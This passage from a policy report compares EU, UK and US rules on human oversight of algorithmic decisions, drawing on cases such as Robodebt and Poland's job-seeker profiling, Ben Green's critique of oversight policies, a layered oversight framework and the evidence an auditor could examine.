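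| Rule | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies; changes under negotiation |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Apply since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, support for staff's AI literacy | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 10, 14 and 26, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
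| The same articles, AI in products such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| The same articles, older systems for public authorities | Compliance due by 2 August 2030 |

If a company's high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. For some products, the Commission may limit Article 14's oversight requirement where other EU safety law protects people equally well. Today, a private employer in the EU that uses software to rank applicants must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR and help its staff understand AI, but the AI Act does not yet require it to assign a competent overseer or keep logs.

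### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal rules address a system's purpose more directly. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It treats an agency's AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for such systems or stop using them.

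Those practices include human oversight, training for operators and a route of appeal, which apply mainly to individual cases. Others apply to the whole system. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and write an impact assessment that covers the system's intended purpose, its expected benefit and whether the data suit that purpose. Someone who did not build the system must review the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor its performance and look for harm.

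The rule would have required an agency that bought the hospital's software to write that the software's purpose was to find patients who need care, and to explain why spending data suited that purpose. This comes close to requiring the agency to check its metric against its mission. But the agency does the checking itself, and it could measure the "expected benefit" by the same number the system optimises. Its chief AI officer can also waive a required practice in writing. The rule doesn't bind private companies, so it would not have covered Zillow or the hospital.

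### Assumptions that fail in practice

Whether these rules work depends on what overseers can do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) described Ofqual's powerless advisory group in its 2025 paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. This is one of twelve cases, each illustrating an assumption that the EDPS rejects.

Two of the assumptions concern the technology, namely that a system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual happens. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

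Seven of the assumptions concern how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that a recommendation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the person has the authority and tools to override it, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. They also assume that explanations improve oversight. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. The last of the seven is that oversight can make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to catch them, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to do so.

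The other three are that overseers may not know what to do, may not be able to do it, and may not have the right intentions. Several of the twelve occurred together in Poland's employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

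Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong metric even though people were part of the process. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. It often averaged a year's income across every fortnight. Somebody who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not have caught this error. The EDPS says that staff processed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

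The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The system must let the overseer intervene, and the overseer must have the information needed to judge its output, be free in practice to override it, and intend to reduce the risk. Employers can support these conditions by setting reasonable working hours, allowing enough time for each review and assuring staff that nobody will suffer for overriding the system. According to the EDPS, Robodebt's staff had the power and the understanding they needed, but lacked the intention to reduce the risk because of what their managers asked for.

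These are conditions for catching errors as they happen, the paper's main focus. An overseer could meet all four and still approve a long series of decisions based on the wrong metric. The EDPS partly recognises this in saying that oversight cannot replace testing before use and continued improvement afterwards.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the job the policies assign to them. People tend to defer to the algorithm, are bad at telling when it is wrong, and often make decisions worse when they override it.

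Green argues that oversight requirements cause harm beyond ineffective review. A promise of oversight reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm hurts somebody, the agency and the seller can blame the employee who approved the decision, even though that employee had the least control over the system.

Green's alternative moves the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The justification would have to cover the purpose of the system as well as the software. An agency asked to justify Robodebt, for example, would have had to defend averaging people's income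 before it sent any notices.

The heart-sound experiment supports much of this, but Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny's workers caught many wrong scores, and the Colorado teams seem to have protected children better with a score than without one. Those results fit that claim less well than they fit his remedy, which is for every agency to test its arrangement. The Colorado county knows that its arrangement probably helps because researchers tested it.

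The best reply to Green is that oversight has a purpose besides accuracy. People affected by a decision can take their objections to a person with real authority, and the organisation can hold that person responsible. Dolores Millam recovered the cost of her nursing-home stay because a judge could overrule the insurer. Even a thorough assessment before launch would not have covered the facts of her case. Institutional review also has weaknesses. Agencies would write their own justifications, and a trial in one year is weak evidence of how well oversight will work three years later, with new staff and a new version of the software.

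This reply defends the authority of overseers, but many overseers have none. Naming an accountable person protects nobody if that person is a case manager whose employer expects stays to match a prediction. Green would keep human review but stop treating it as sufficient. An agency can justify the system and test the oversight before using it, then give people a reviewer who can change the result. Neither step replaces the other, because a successful appeal corrects one decision without changing the metric.

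### Oversight in layers

Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. The first two, real-time and systemic oversight, match case-level and system-level review. In the third, compliance oversight, people enforce legal or contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order a model to be retrained because of patients' reports. People at each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer.

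Their example is an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, marks suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a bleed.

| Step | Radiologist, one patient | Hospital, many patients |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Notices a missed bleed or a false alarm | A dashboard shows trends to a clinical safety officer |
| Assess | Judges the danger to the patient | Weighs the effect of over-treatment and under-treatment |
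| Decide | Overrides the AI | A committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients |
| Intervene | Corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the affected uses and informs the vendor |

An invented case shows why the right-hand column is necessary. Suppose the AI tends to miss bleeds in people who have had brain surgery, and this happens ten times a year in a hospital with 20 radiologists. Each radiologist would see one such miss every two years on average and would probably not suspect a pattern. Someone who read all ten corrected reports together would be much more likely to notice that they involved the same kind of patient.

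Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record the task, the AI, the overseers and their powers. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These were planning exercises, so they don't show whether organisations using the template catch more errors.

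The template has separate entries for a task's goals, such as timely decisions, and its measurable outcomes, such as operational efficiency. Comparing the two is up to the organisation, and the framework is voluntary.

### What an auditor could check

An inspector can verify some of these requirements from documents, but others need testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments on how well oversight works, which take far more resources.

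| Requirement | What an auditor could examine | What that would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Article 26) | The logs and their dates | Whether anybody reads them |
| Give overseers authority (Article 26) | Override records, staff targets and disciplinary files | Whether the overrides were right |
| Give them training and support (Article 26) | Training records and cases per reviewer per day | Whether the training worked |
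| Enable awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How they behave when no test is under way |
| Monitor the system (Article 26, US memorandum) | Dated reports and what staff did about bad figures | Whether the reports track the right figure |
| State purpose and expected benefit (US memorandum) | The assessment, then results from outside data | Benefits that nobody thought to measure |
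| Show that oversight works (Green) | A trial with and without reviewers | Whether the result still holds later |
| Name the overseers and their powers (Gaube and colleagues) | The completed template, compared with interviews | Whether they would act in time |

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest requirement to enforce. The AI Act puts this duty on the provider, who can print a warning but does not set the workload or targets of the people who read it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on providers because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. An auditor would learn more from override records and staff targets than from the warning, as naviHealth's internal documents show.

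Only the assessment of purpose and benefit, and the justification that Green proposes, would lead an auditor to ask whether the metric is the right one. Paperwork cannot settle either, so the auditor would need an independent outcome measure, such as the hospital records in Colorado, and the power to obtain it. WISeR's audits use Medicare's coverage rules as their standard, so they cannot show what happened to a patient after a refusal.
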